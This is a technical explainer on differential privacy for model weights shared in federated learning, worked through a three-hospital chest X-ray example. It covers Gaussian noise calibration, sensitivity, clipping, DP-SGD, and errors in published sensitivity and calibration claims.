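# Differentially private noise on shared model weights: privacy budget, accuracy and repeated exchange

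## What is shared when models are exchanged, and what differential privacy promises

In federated learning, several organisations or devices train one neural network together while each keeps its data on its own machines. They exchange the network's weights, also called parameters, rather than their records. The weights are the d numbers that determine the network's output for any input, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. The adjusted weights still reveal something about the examples, so participants can add random noise to the weights before sharing them. If the noise satisfies the mathematical definition called differential privacy, there is a provable limit on what others can infer.

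A shared model is a list of numbers in a fixed order, one for each weight in the network. Even small networks have many weights. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that named federated learning, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained two networks to read handwritten digits, one with 199,210 weights and the other with 1,663,370.

Suppose three hospitals, North, East and West, want a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each holds m = 10,000 labelled images and is not allowed to share them. The hospitals are the clients, so N = 3, and a university runs the server that coordinates them.

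### One round of federated averaging

A round starts when the server sends the current weights to the hospitals. North then trains on its own X-rays. It takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient (the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error on that batch), shifts the weights a short step that way, and repeats this over the whole archive, perhaps several times. East and West do the same with theirs. All three send their new weights back, and the server averages them, giving each client k a share proportional to its number of records m_k:

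w_new = Σ_k (m_k / Σ_j m_j) · w_k

Here the archives are equally large, so the result is the plain mean. If the archives return 0.42, 0.48 and 0.51 for one weight, its new value is 0.47. The server sends out the averaged model and the next round begins. There are T rounds in all.

A client may instead send only its update, the difference between the weights it received and its weights after training. The choice doesn't affect privacy, because the server has the weights it sent out and can calculate either one from the other.

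Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not, in general, give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged model was bad when the classifiers had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either classifier alone. Federated averaging relies on this by starting all clients from the same weights in every round.

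Clients can also exchange models without a server. In the peer-to-peer version that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes, each client takes a training step and then averages its weights with those of its neighbours in a communication network. There is no single global model, but the local models gradually converge on one another. North would send its weights directly to East and West, so both would see North's own model instead of only the average they would receive from a server.

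### The honest-but-curious recipient

The standard adversary in privacy analyses is a weak one, an honest-but-curious recipient who follows the protocol but keeps and studies every message. This is usually the server, since it receives every client's message in every round. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore requires protection against a server that holds the full transcript of the training. In *Belt and Braces*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat both the server and the other clients as possible inside adversaries, and add outsiders such as eavesdroppers and the eventual users of the model.

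Clients can work together to recover another client's model from the published mean. If East and West share their models with each other, they can multiply the mean by three and subtract both models to get North's exact weights.

Those weights carry traces of the X-rays because each training step moves them by an average of contributions from individual images. North therefore sends its starting point, which everyone knows, plus the accumulated contributions. McMahan and colleagues describe an extreme case, a simple text model with one input per vocabulary word, in which the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a person typed. They also point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains far less. Even so, an update with far less information than 10,000 X-rays can still include one of them. *Advances and Open Problems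 in Federated Learning* acknowledges that plain federated learning comes with no formal guarantee of privacy.

### The definition

Differential privacy compares two worlds. Let D be North's archive and let D′ be a neighbouring dataset, which means one that differs from D in a single protected unit, for now one X-ray. Let M be the whole randomised procedure that turns an archive into a message, noise included. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible messages,

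Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The set S can stand for any conclusion a recipient might draw. Suppose the server has a detector that uses North's weights to test whether a certain patient's X-ray was in the archive, and that it gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If δ is negligible, the detector can correctly raise the alarm when the X-ray is there at most 1.1% of the time with ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7% with ε = 1. With ε = 5, the inequality, applied in both directions, allows a detection rate of up to about 99%, which is almost no protection against this detector.

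The term δ allows the bound to fail by a small amount. In their survey *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure could publish someone's record outright and still satisfy the definition. For example, publishing one X-ray picked at random from 10,000 satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

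The formula does not depend on what the recipient already knows. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, stress that the guarantee makes no assumption about how the data arose, because a recipient with side knowledge could overturn any such assumption. Differential privacy limits only the difference made by including a patient's image in the archive, so a recipient may still learn something about that patient. For example, a recipient who has the finished classifier and a copy of the patient's X-ray can run the classifier on it and get a diagnosis. This would have worked almost as well if the image had never entered the archive.

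Authors define "differs in one record" differently. Fu and colleagues add or remove a record, while Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, replace one record with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record gives only a weaker guarantee of 2ε for replacing one (with δ = 0). Two papers that report the same ε may therefore offer different protection. Most analyses also assume that only one client holds each record. If North and East both hold a patient's X-ray, it affects the messages both hospitals send, and a bound for either hospital alone understates that patient's exposure.

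### Post-processing

Once a message satisfies the definition, no later computation on it can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. For a fixed function f, this follows because f(M(D)) is in a set S exactly when M(D) is in the set of messages that f maps into S, and the inequality covers that set too.

Much of private federated learning relies on this property. If North's noisy weights are private, then the server's average, the model it sends out and any product that someone builds on that model are also private for North's patients. Liu and colleagues conclude that when each hospital trains privately on its own archive, joining the federation uses no extra privacy budget, because a hospital uses its budget when it consults its records, not when it shares the result. A hospital that later fine-tunes the shared model on its own X-rays consults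 its records again and so uses more of its budget.

### Who adds the noise

Under central differential privacy, North, East and West send exact weights or updates to the server, which averages them, adds noise to the average and releases only the noisy version. The guarantee covers the sequence of released models but, as *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains, gives no privacy from the server itself. An attacker who compromises the university's server gets the hospitals' exact models.

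Under local differential privacy, each hospital adds noise to its own message before sending it. The guarantee holds for the message itself, so the hospital need not trust any recipient.

Accuracy falls when clients trust the server less. In *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) proved how large the drop is for convex losses and clients with similar data. Up to constants and logarithms, the best achievable excess error due to privacy is √d/(εm√N) when each client protects its own messages and √d/(εmN) in the central model. The first error is larger by a factor of √N, which is about 1.7 for three hospitals and 100 for ten thousand phones. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, but the reason for the gap also applies to them. When the server averages independent noise from N clients, the noise shrinks only by a factor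 of √N.

How well a participant's update is protected depends on more than where the noise is added. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post by NIST, the US standards agency, describes a scheme in which each participant adds a little noise to its update, so that the sum has enough noise to protect the trained model. Fu and colleagues note that each message in such a scheme is only weakly protected. Such schemes therefore need secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum to the server. Without it, the server could read North's weights with only a fraction of the intended noise.

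### Which unit the noise protects

Differential privacy also requires choosing what counts as one unit of data. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record at record level, and in all of one client's data at client level. The client-level guarantee therefore hides whether a client took part.

Client-level privacy suits phones, because each client is one person with thousands of messages. For hospitals, Liu and colleagues argue that it protects the wrong party, because the patients need privacy, while the hospital's participation may be public knowledge and the law may even require its disclosure. Client-level privacy also requires a lot of noise when there are few clients, because the classifier would have to come out nearly the same with or without a third of all the X-rays.

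Client-level protection implies record-level protection at the same ε, but a record-level guarantee weakens for groups of records. With δ = 0, a record-level bound of ε becomes kε for a group of k records. If ε = 1, the bound is 4 for a patient with four X-rays at North and 10,000 for North's entire archive, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

The two choices are independent, and for the three hospitals they combine as follows.

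| Noise added by | Protected unit | What the server sees of North | What East and West see | What the noise hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server (central) | Record | Exact weights | Noisy average | One X-ray, from everyone except the server and North |
| Server (central) | Client | Exact weights | Noisier average | North's whole archive, from everyone except the server and North |
| Each hospital (local) | Record | Noisy weights | Average of noisy weights | One X-ray, from everyone outside North |
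| Each hospital (local) | Client | Much noisier weights | Average of much noisier weights | North's whole archive, from everyone outside North |

Writers often treat central and user-level differential privacy as the same thing. Flower's *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for a widely used federated learning framework, states that the central approach "is also known as user-level DP", although a trusted server can also protect single records.

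### Two meanings of "local"

The word "local" causes the worst confusion. In the classical local model, which Kasiviswanathan and colleagues formalised, each person randomises their own data before anyone collects it, so they don't have to trust a hospital with it. Their example is a survey technique from the statistician Warner, in which a respondent answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. Either answer is at most twice as likely under one truth as under the other, so ε = ln 2, about 0.69. Since a person's data form a dataset of size one, any two possible inputs count as neighbours, and the noise has to mask the person's entire contribution. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* extends this to a client with many records by requiring the guarantee to hold between its dataset and any other dataset it might have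 had.

Many federated learning papers use the term "local differential privacy" for a weaker guarantee that protects individual records. Kim, Günlü and Schaefer (2021), in *Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy*, define their guarantee over neighbouring datasets drawn from within one user's data. *PAC-DP* (2026) explicitly uses the term "record-level local DP", compares batches that differ in exactly one record, and excludes from its guarantee whether a client took part in a given round. Fu and colleagues report that many articles classify record-level protection as local differential privacy because both assume a server that is not fully trusted.

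Lowy and Razaviyayn call the weaker notion inter-silo record-level differential privacy, a silo being an organisation that holds many people's data. It requires that everything a hospital sends, over all rounds, satisfy the definition for each single record. Patients must then trust their own hospital, but not the server or the other hospitals. This is reasonable for North's patients, because the hospital already has their X-rays and its doctors need to see the images unscrambled. The same guarantee is poor for phone users, because it hides any single message, but a habit that runs through a thousand messages may show clearly in the weights. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) notes that the two notions coincide only when a client holds a single record.

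Peers that exchange models directly have no server to add the noise for them. Ren and colleagues consider this riskier than facing one untrusted server, because devices in a changing network may send their weights to unfamiliar neighbours. Each peer therefore has to add noise to its own messages, but this doesn't settle which unit the noise should protect. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) analyses both units. At record level, it can also count the randomness of training towards privacy, because each step uses a random subset of a peer's data and often misses the record in question.

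## How much Gaussian noise one shared model needs

Suppose North sends its trained weights, a vector of d numbers, to the server once. Before sending them, North adds to each number an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This procedure is the Gaussian mechanism. North chooses only σ, and the right value depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest distance the vector can move when one protected unit changes. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This section takes Δ as given, although North must enforce it by limiting each record's influence on the weights.

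### The classical rule

The best-known formula for σ comes from a 2014 textbook by Dwork and Roth:

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the sensitivity and inversely proportional to ε. It hardly depends on δ, since tightening δ from 10^-5 to 10^-6 increases it by only 9%. The proof covers values of ε up to 1.

At the edge of that range, with ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, North would add noise with σ = √(2 ln 125,000) Δ ≈ 4.84Δ to every weight.

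This is more than the guarantee requires. The classical proof uses the privacy loss of a message, the logarithm of how many times more likely the message is with the X-ray in the archive than without it. For Gaussian noise, this loss is normally distributed with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ². The proof requires a σ for which the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, but it estimates this probability with a convenient, loose bound.

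### The exact condition

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, removed both sources of slack. They proved that the Gaussian mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The condition holds for every ε, large or small.

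The formula comes from applying the definition of differential privacy to the set S of all messages whose privacy loss exceeds ε, because this set comes closest to breaking the guarantee. The first Φ is the probability of S when the X-ray is in the archive, and the second Φ is its probability when the X-ray is absent. The classical proof ignores the second term, although the definition allows North to subtract it.

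No formula gives σ directly, but the left side falls steadily as σ grows, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient value by repeatedly halving an interval. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, that value is σ = 3.73Δ. The first term is then 0.0001616 and the second, including its factor of e, is 0.0001516, so they differ by 10^-5. Without the second term, North would need σ = 4.38Δ, and the loose bound on the probability raises this to 4.84Δ.

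In this example, the exact calibration gives the same guarantee with 41% less noise variance. A hospital that follows the classical rule at ε = 1 actually gets a δ of about 4 × 10^-8, more than 200 times smaller than its target.

### One number for one release

The exact condition depends on Δ and σ only through their ratio, μ = Δ/σ. This ratio is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, which Dong, Roth and Su introduced in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). A procedure satisfies it at level μ if telling the two worlds apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, with standard deviation 1 in both cases.

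Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the privacy analysis of a million noisy weights reduces to that of a single number. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that one lies along the line between North's exact weights with the X-ray and its exact weights without it. On the other d − 1 axes, the message has the same distribution with or without the X-ray, so a recipient learns nothing from those coordinates about whether it was included. On the remaining axis, the recipient sees one normal variable with standard deviation σ, whose mean shifts by at most Δ when the X-ray is added or removed. This is why d appears in neither calibration rule.

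A single pair (ε, δ) describes the noise less completely than μ does, because each μ corresponds to a whole curve of such pairs. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculated what different values of μ mean for an attacker. The last column below applies their results to a detector like the server's, which raises a false alarm 1% of the time.

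| μ | σ | ε at δ = 10^-5 | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10Δ | 0.34 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 4Δ | 0.93 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2Δ | 2 | 3.4% |
| 1 | Δ | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.5Δ | 10 | 37% |

North's exact calibration, σ = 3.73Δ, corresponds to μ = 0.27 and a detection rate of at most 2.0% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 2.7% limit calculated from ε = 1 alone overstates the risk, because the detection rate under Gaussian noise doesn't reach it at that false-alarm rate. For organisations whose policy already sets a pure ε (δ = 0), Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion, so a policy of ε = 1 gives σ = 5Δ.

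Work on federated training increasingly uses μ for this reason. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) uses μ because it accounts exactly for Gaussian noise. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that peers exchange directly.

### What goes wrong at ε = 50

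Authors often apply the classical rule well above ε = 1. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies clients that add Gaussian noise to their weights before uploading them. The paper states the rule for ε between 0 and 1, but its experiments on handwritten digits use ε = 50, 60 and 100, with δ = 0.01.

For a single upload at ε = 50, the rule gives σ = √(2 ln 125)/50 · Δ = 0.062Δ, so μ = 16.1. In the exact condition, the first term is then Φ(4.94), which is 4 × 10^-7 below 1, and the second is e^50 · Φ(−11.15), about 2 × 10^-7. The actual δ is therefore about 0.9999994, not the stated 0.01. Any procedure satisfies the definition with δ = 1, so this guarantee provides almost no protection.

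With μ = 16.1, the privacy loss has a mean of μ²/2, or 129, and a standard deviation of 16.1, so nearly every message North could send has a loss far above the permitted 50. A recipient who knew both candidate vectors and picked the one nearer the message would be wrong about four times in 10^16.

To satisfy ε = 50 and δ = 0.01, North needs σ = 0.125Δ, twice what the rule gives. The privacy statement would then be true but not useful, because the same recipient would still be wrong only about three times in 100,000. This calculation applies to a single upload. For more, Wei and colleagues multiply σ by the number of uploads that an eavesdropper may see.

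Changing the constant 1.25 cannot fix the rule. Balle and Wang proved that for large ε, at any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε). This minimum shrinks as 1/√ε, but the rule's σ shrinks as 1/ε, so the rule gives too little noise once ε is large enough. At ε = 50, the minimum is 0.1Δ and the rule gives 0.062Δ.

The rule still gives enough noise when ε is just above 1. In *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculated that at δ = 10^-5 it gives enough until ε reaches 8.43, although the original proof doesn't cover these values. They also listed twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that had used the rule when ε was too large for it. Most of the shortfalls were smaller than in the example above. Several papers used ε = 10 with δ = 0.01, which makes σ 11% too small and the true δ about 0.04.

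The mistake has outlived the correction. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) warns that authors still overlook the restriction on ε and report incorrect guarantees. Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, state the rule for any ε above 0, though they compute the guarantees in their own experiments numerically and so don't depend on it. For anyone who wants a formula rather than a search, Zhao and colleagues offer one that is valid for every ε, provided δ is below 0.5:

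σ = Δ · (c + √(c² + ε)) / (ε√2), with c = √(ln(2/(√(16δ + 1) − 1)))

It gives 4.61Δ at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, and 0.129Δ at ε = 50 and δ = 0.01. The second value is slightly above the exact minimum.

### The cost of a long vector

The number of weights doesn't affect the σ that North needs for a given Δ, but it greatly affects how much the noise distorts the model. Each of the d weights receives its own noise, and the squares of these noise values add up to about dσ², so the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. For a network with one million weights, this is 1,000σ, and a typical draw differs from it by less than 0.2%.

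The signal does not grow in the same way. Only North's update tells the server anything new, and North clips it, which means scaling it down if necessary so that its length is at most C. The ratio of noise to signal is then at least

σ√d / C = (Δ/C) · (√d/μ).

Suppose the noise has to hide North's whole update, so that Δ = C. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, σ is 3.73C and the noise has length 3,730C, thousands of times the length of the update. Protecting a single record takes much less noise if one record can move the update only a little. If one X-ray can shift it by at most C/1,000, the same guarantee needs noise of length 3.7C, which is still longer than the update. A network with four times as many weights doubles either figure. Methods that send fewer numbers reduce the factor √d.

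Averaging the updates of N clients shrinks the length of the noise by a factor of √N, to σ√(d/N), but keeps what the updates have in common. If a trusted server adds the noise once, after averaging, it can add even less noise, because one client's update moves the mean by at most C/N. The table gives the length of the noise as a multiple of C, for one million weights and Δ = C.

| Clients averaged | Each client adds noise | Trusted server adds noise |
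|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,730 | 3,730 |
| 3 | 2,150 | 1,240 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 0.04 |

Three hospitals gain almost nothing from averaging. If each client adds its own noise, it takes about 14 million clients to reduce the averaged noise to the length of one clipped update. Real deployments have far fewer. Google's federated learning typically involves between 1,000 and 100,000 clients per round, and models have between a million and a billion parameters, according to *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025). With a billion parameters and 100,000 clients, the averaged noise would be about 370 times as long as a clipped update. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that all the clients' updates point the same way. When they don't, the mean update is shorter than C.

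A ratio above 1 does not rule out learning, because the noise is spread over a million directions. In any single direction, the standard deviation of the noise in the mean is only σ/√N, or 0.037C with 10,000 clients. An update of length C would stand out clearly to someone who knew which direction to examine, but the server doesn't know this in advance and has to apply the whole noisy vector.

The server could try to clean the vector first, since it has σ and post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Balle and Wang tested such methods on a map of New York taxi journeys with 3,784 road junctions, where smoothing removed much of the noise because neighbouring junctions tend to have similar traffic. Without such a pattern, the standard approach is to shrink all coordinates towards zero by a common factor. For an update of length C averaged over 10,000 clients, with noise of length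 37C, the best factor is about 0.0007. This reduces the error from 37C to about C, but the server could get the same error by discarding the update and sending back the old model.

Averaging also strengthens privacy against anyone who sees only the mean. One record moves the mean by Δ/N and the noise in it has standard deviation σ/√N, so μ falls from Δ/σ to Δ/(σ√N). Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, use this lower μ as the benchmark that peers without a server should try to match. For the three hospitals, μ would drop from 0.27 to 0.15. Against the server, which receives North's own message, μ stays at 0.27. East can subtract its own noise from the mean, so only the noise from North and West protects North's patients from East, and μ is 0.19.

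### Why not Laplace noise

The oldest mechanism in differential privacy adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. This mechanism satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that Gaussian noise cannot do this at any ε, because a rare draw can produce an arbitrarily large privacy loss.

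Laplace noise is nevertheless a poor choice for long vectors, because it is normally scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates instead of the Euclidean distance. If a record changes a million weights by equal amounts and the Euclidean distance is Δ, the absolute changes add up to 1,000Δ. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise on each weight then has a standard deviation of 1,414Δ, compared with 3.73Δ for Gaussian noise with δ = 10^-5. For a single number, Laplace noise is smaller, at 1.41Δ compared with 3.73Δ. With these settings, Gaussian noise is smaller for vectors with seven or more coordinates.

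Much of this gap comes from requiring δ = 0. *Count on Your Elders* (2024) shows that if a small δ is acceptable, Laplace noise can also be scaled to the Euclidean distance, with a limited loss of accuracy. In *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ2 Mechanism*, Joseph, Kulesza and Yu (2025) studied noise whose density falls exponentially with the length of the noise vector. Its error was lower than that of both Laplace and Gaussian noise across the settings they tried, but its advantage over Gaussian noise disappears as d grows, so it would help little with a model of a million weights. Rinberg and colleagues trained models privately with a family of noise distributions ranging from Laplace to Gaussian, and Gaussian noise did at least as well as the others.

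Gaussian noise is also easier to account for when several parties add it. The sum of independent normal variables is normal, so the guarantees of individual clients combine at the server, as *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* notes. The same property simplifies the arithmetic when one client sends many noisy models.

### Noise on a real computer

All these guarantees assume noise drawn from a continuous range of real numbers. Computers store numbers in floating-point format, which can represent only some values, with uneven gaps between them, so a simple noise generator can produce only certain outputs. After North adds noise to a weight, the sum may be reachable from one original weight but not from another. A recipient who spots such a sum can rule out one of the two worlds with certainty, however large σ is.

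*Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated the attack against the Gaussian mechanism, including on neural networks trained with noisy gradients, with success rates of up to 92.56%. Generators that draw whole-number noise avoid the gaps, but the common implementations took an amount of time that depended on the size of the noise. An observer who timed them could recover a sum protected with discrete Laplace noise in up to 99.65% of attempts.

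## Limiting how far one record can move the weights

The noise calculations require a value for Δ, which is hard to find for trained weights. Suppose North trains twice from the same starting weights, once on its archive and once on the archive with one X-ray replaced. The first step hardly differs, because one image contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average gradient. After that, the two runs compute gradients at slightly different weights, so the other 9,999 images contribute differently too, and the gap between the runs' weights can grow at every step.

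*Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) separates these two effects. Data sensitivity is the gap that opens when both runs start from the same weights but use different data. Model sensitivity is the gap that remains when they use the same data but start from different weights. If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two sets of weights, one step of size η can stretch an existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηL. For K steps on the full archive, with no image's gradient longer than G, the two effects together give

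Δ ≤ (2G / mL) · ((1 + ηL)^K − 1).

With G = 1, L = 10, η = 0.01 and m = 10,000, this bound is 0.28 after 100 steps and about 3,800 after 200. The second figure is useless because 200 steps of length 0.01 move each run by at most 2, so the runs cannot end more than 4 apart. For a neural network, North also lacks reliable values for G and L. *The Relative Gaussian Mechanism and its Application to Private Gradient Descent* (2023) notes that sensitivity bounds are often hard to evaluate and that enforcing one, for instance by clipping, is generally better.

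### Clipping what the hospital sends

As a formula, clipping a vector v to length C is

clip(v) = v / max(1, ‖v‖/C)

The simplest option is for North to train as usual, clip the finished weights to length at most C, add noise once and send the result. Two vectors of length at most C are never more than 2C apart, so Δ = 2C. This bound holds for any network and training procedure, whether one X-ray changes or all 10,000 do. North therefore gets client-level protection, and has to add enough noise for it, even if it only wants to protect single patients.

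The drawback is that C has to be large, because a small C would shrink the whole network towards zero. Suppose the network has a million weights with a typical size of 0.05, so the whole vector has length 50, and one round of training moves it by a distance of 1. With C = 50, Δ is 100, and the exact calibration for ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5 adds noise with σ = 373 to every weight. Most of this noise hides the starting weights, which everyone already has.

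North can avoid this by clipping and adding noise to its update instead. The sensitivity is again 2C, but C = 1 is now enough, so σ falls to 7.5. *Federated Cross-Domain Click-Through Rate Prediction With Large Language Model Augmentation* (2025) uses this bound for datasets that differ in one data point, where the message is a client's clipped gradient. The earlier noise tables used Δ = C because they compared North's update with a zero update from an absent hospital. Those figures double if North's update is compared with the update from any other archive it might have had.

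A trusted server can also clip the updates, as in a version that Flower documents. If each update is clipped to norm C, replacing one client's update moves a plain mean of N updates by at most 2C/N.

### Clipping each image's gradient

To protect one X-ray with less noise, North has to limit the influence of each X-ray separately. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each local step, North

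1. draws a batch of B images,
2. computes the gradient for each image separately and clips it to length C,
3. adds up the clipped gradients and adds normal noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate of the sum, where z is the noise multiplier,
4. divides by B and moves the weights a step in the opposite direction.

After K steps, North sends its weights without further noise. The guarantee carries over to them by post-processing.

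Adding or removing an X-ray changes the sum in the third step by one vector of length at most C, so Δ = C. Replacing an X-ray gives Δ = 2C. *DP-SAPF* (2026) proves the first bound and notes that it doesn't depend on the number of weights. The same z therefore gives the same guarantee whether North trains the whole network or a small part of it.

Here North may also divide the sensitivity by the number of images. In *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), each client averages the clipped gradients of all m records in its dataset, so replacing one record moves the average by at most 2C/m. For one such step at ε = 1, defined by adding or removing one record, the noise in North's average has σ = 3.73C/10,000 and a length of 0.37C over a million weights. The noise on a clipped update has a length of 7,460C, although C there limits the whole update rather than one image's gradient.

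DP-SGD also removes the growing gap between the two runs. The weights after each step are already a private output, so the analysis of the next step can treat them as known and equal in both runs, leaving only that step's data sensitivity. But North makes K noisy releases instead of one, and their privacy losses add up. It must also compute a separate gradient for every image, which takes longer than computing one for the batch.

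| What North clips | When it adds noise | Δ for each addition of noise | Unit protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Once, before sending | 2C | One X-ray or the whole archive |
| Update | Once, before sending | 2C, with a much smaller C | One X-ray or the whole archive |
| Each image's gradient | At every local step | C if an X-ray is added or removed, 2C if replaced | One X-ray |

### Models with a provably small sensitivity

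For some simpler models, North can prove that Δ shrinks as the archive grows, even without clipping. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, one that curves upwards in every direction with a curvature of at least λ and so has a single minimum. Logistic regression meets this condition if the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights.

Let w be the minimum for North's archive D and w′ the minimum for the archive D′ with one X-ray replaced. At w, the gradient of the loss on D is zero. The loss on D′ differs from it in only one of m terms, so its gradient at w has a length of at most 2G/m, where G limits the gradient of one image's loss without the penalty. Strong convexity also means that at a distance r from the minimum, the gradient is at least λr long. The distance between w and w′ therefore satisfies

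‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2G / (λm).

For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, G is 1. With λ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, Δ is at most 0.02, and doubling the size of the archive halves this bound.

The same bound of 2G/(λm) holds even if North stops before the exact minimum, provided the loss is also smooth and the steps are small enough. Each step then shrinks the existing gap by a factor of 1 − ηλ, and the changed X-ray adds at most 2ηG/m, so the total gap stays below the bound. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* applies this contraction to noise that clients add during training, so that noise from early steps shrinks geometrically over later ones. Neither argument covers networks with hidden layers, because their losses are not convex.

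### Clipping bias and the choice of C

Clipping changes what the network learns, even without noise. Suppose that in a batch of ten images, nine have a gradient of +1 for a certain weight and one has a gradient of −9. The average is zero, so the weight should not move. Clipping to C = 1 turns the −9 into −1, which raises the average to 0.8 and moves the weight. This error, called clipping bias, stays the same in a larger batch with the same mixture of images, although the noise in the average is smaller.

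*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives a general limit on the bias. If n_c of n vectors are longer than C, clipping shifts their average by at most

√( (n_c / n²) · Σ (‖x_i‖ − C)² ),

where the sum runs over the clipped vectors. In the example this is √(8²/100) = 0.8, exactly the shift that occurs. The formula depends on how many vectors exceed C and by how much, so the images that pull hardest against the majority cause most of the bias. In North's archive, these may well be rare forms of pneumonia, which the classifier most needs to learn from.

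With C = 9, the bias in the example disappears, but the noise is nine times as large. *DP-LAC* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for language models, where too large a C adds excessive noise and too small a C causes severe bias. Its method, one of several adaptive schemes, lowers C during training as the gradients shrink. A fixed C is simpler, but if North picks it by looking at its own gradients, the choice reveals something about the X-rays, and North has to count it in the privacy budget.

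The balance is different if the clients can't set the noise level. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) studies devices that send their updates by radio and rely on the channel's noise for privacy. For a given channel, a larger C weakens the privacy guarantee rather than increasing the noise.

### Noising before aggregation

Wei and colleagues' influential scheme, "noising before model aggregation" (NbAFL), clips the weights after local training, but they claim a far smaller sensitivity than 2C. They treat the server as honest and want to protect the clients from outsiders who intercept messages.

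1. The server sends out the current global weights.
2. Each client searches for the weights that minimise its average loss plus a penalty, λ/2 times the squared distance from the global weights.
3. The client clips these weights to length C.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with E times the σ of the classical rule, where E is the number of its uploads that an outsider may see, and uploads the result.
5. The server averages the uploads. If the number of rounds T is greater than E√N, it adds more noise, because outsiders can see all T broadcasts.
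6. The server broadcasts the new global weights, and the next round begins.

With 50 clients and 25 rounds, for example, the server adds its own noise if outsiders may see one upload per client, because 25 exceeds √50 ≈ 7.1. If they may see four uploads per client, the clients' noise is enough by this rule.

Wei and colleagues set Δ = 2C/m, where m is the number of records at the smallest client. For North, this is 10,000 times smaller than 2C. To derive it, they write the trained weights as the minimiser of the average loss over all records, then equate this with the average of m separate minimisers, one for each record. If the two were equal, replacing a record would change only one of the m terms. Each term has length at most C, so the average would move by at most 2C/m.

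The equality fails for most losses but holds in special cases such as squared distance. The number with the smallest average squared distance to a set of numerical records is their mean, and the number with the smallest squared distance to a single record is the record itself.

Absolute loss gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the model is a single number w, each record is a number x, and the loss is |w − x|. The median of the records minimises the average loss. With m = 2k + 1 records, k at −C and k + 1 at C, the median is C. Changing one record from C to −C moves the median to −C, so the minimiser moves by 2C, whatever m is. The average of the separate minimisers, which is the mean of the records, moves by only 2C/m. With C = 1 and 10,001 records, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.0002, but the true value is 2.

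The formula also fails for a smooth loss, which Wei and colleagues assume in their convergence analysis. If we round off the sharp corner of the absolute loss within a distance h of each record, the minimiser still moves by more than 2C − 2h.

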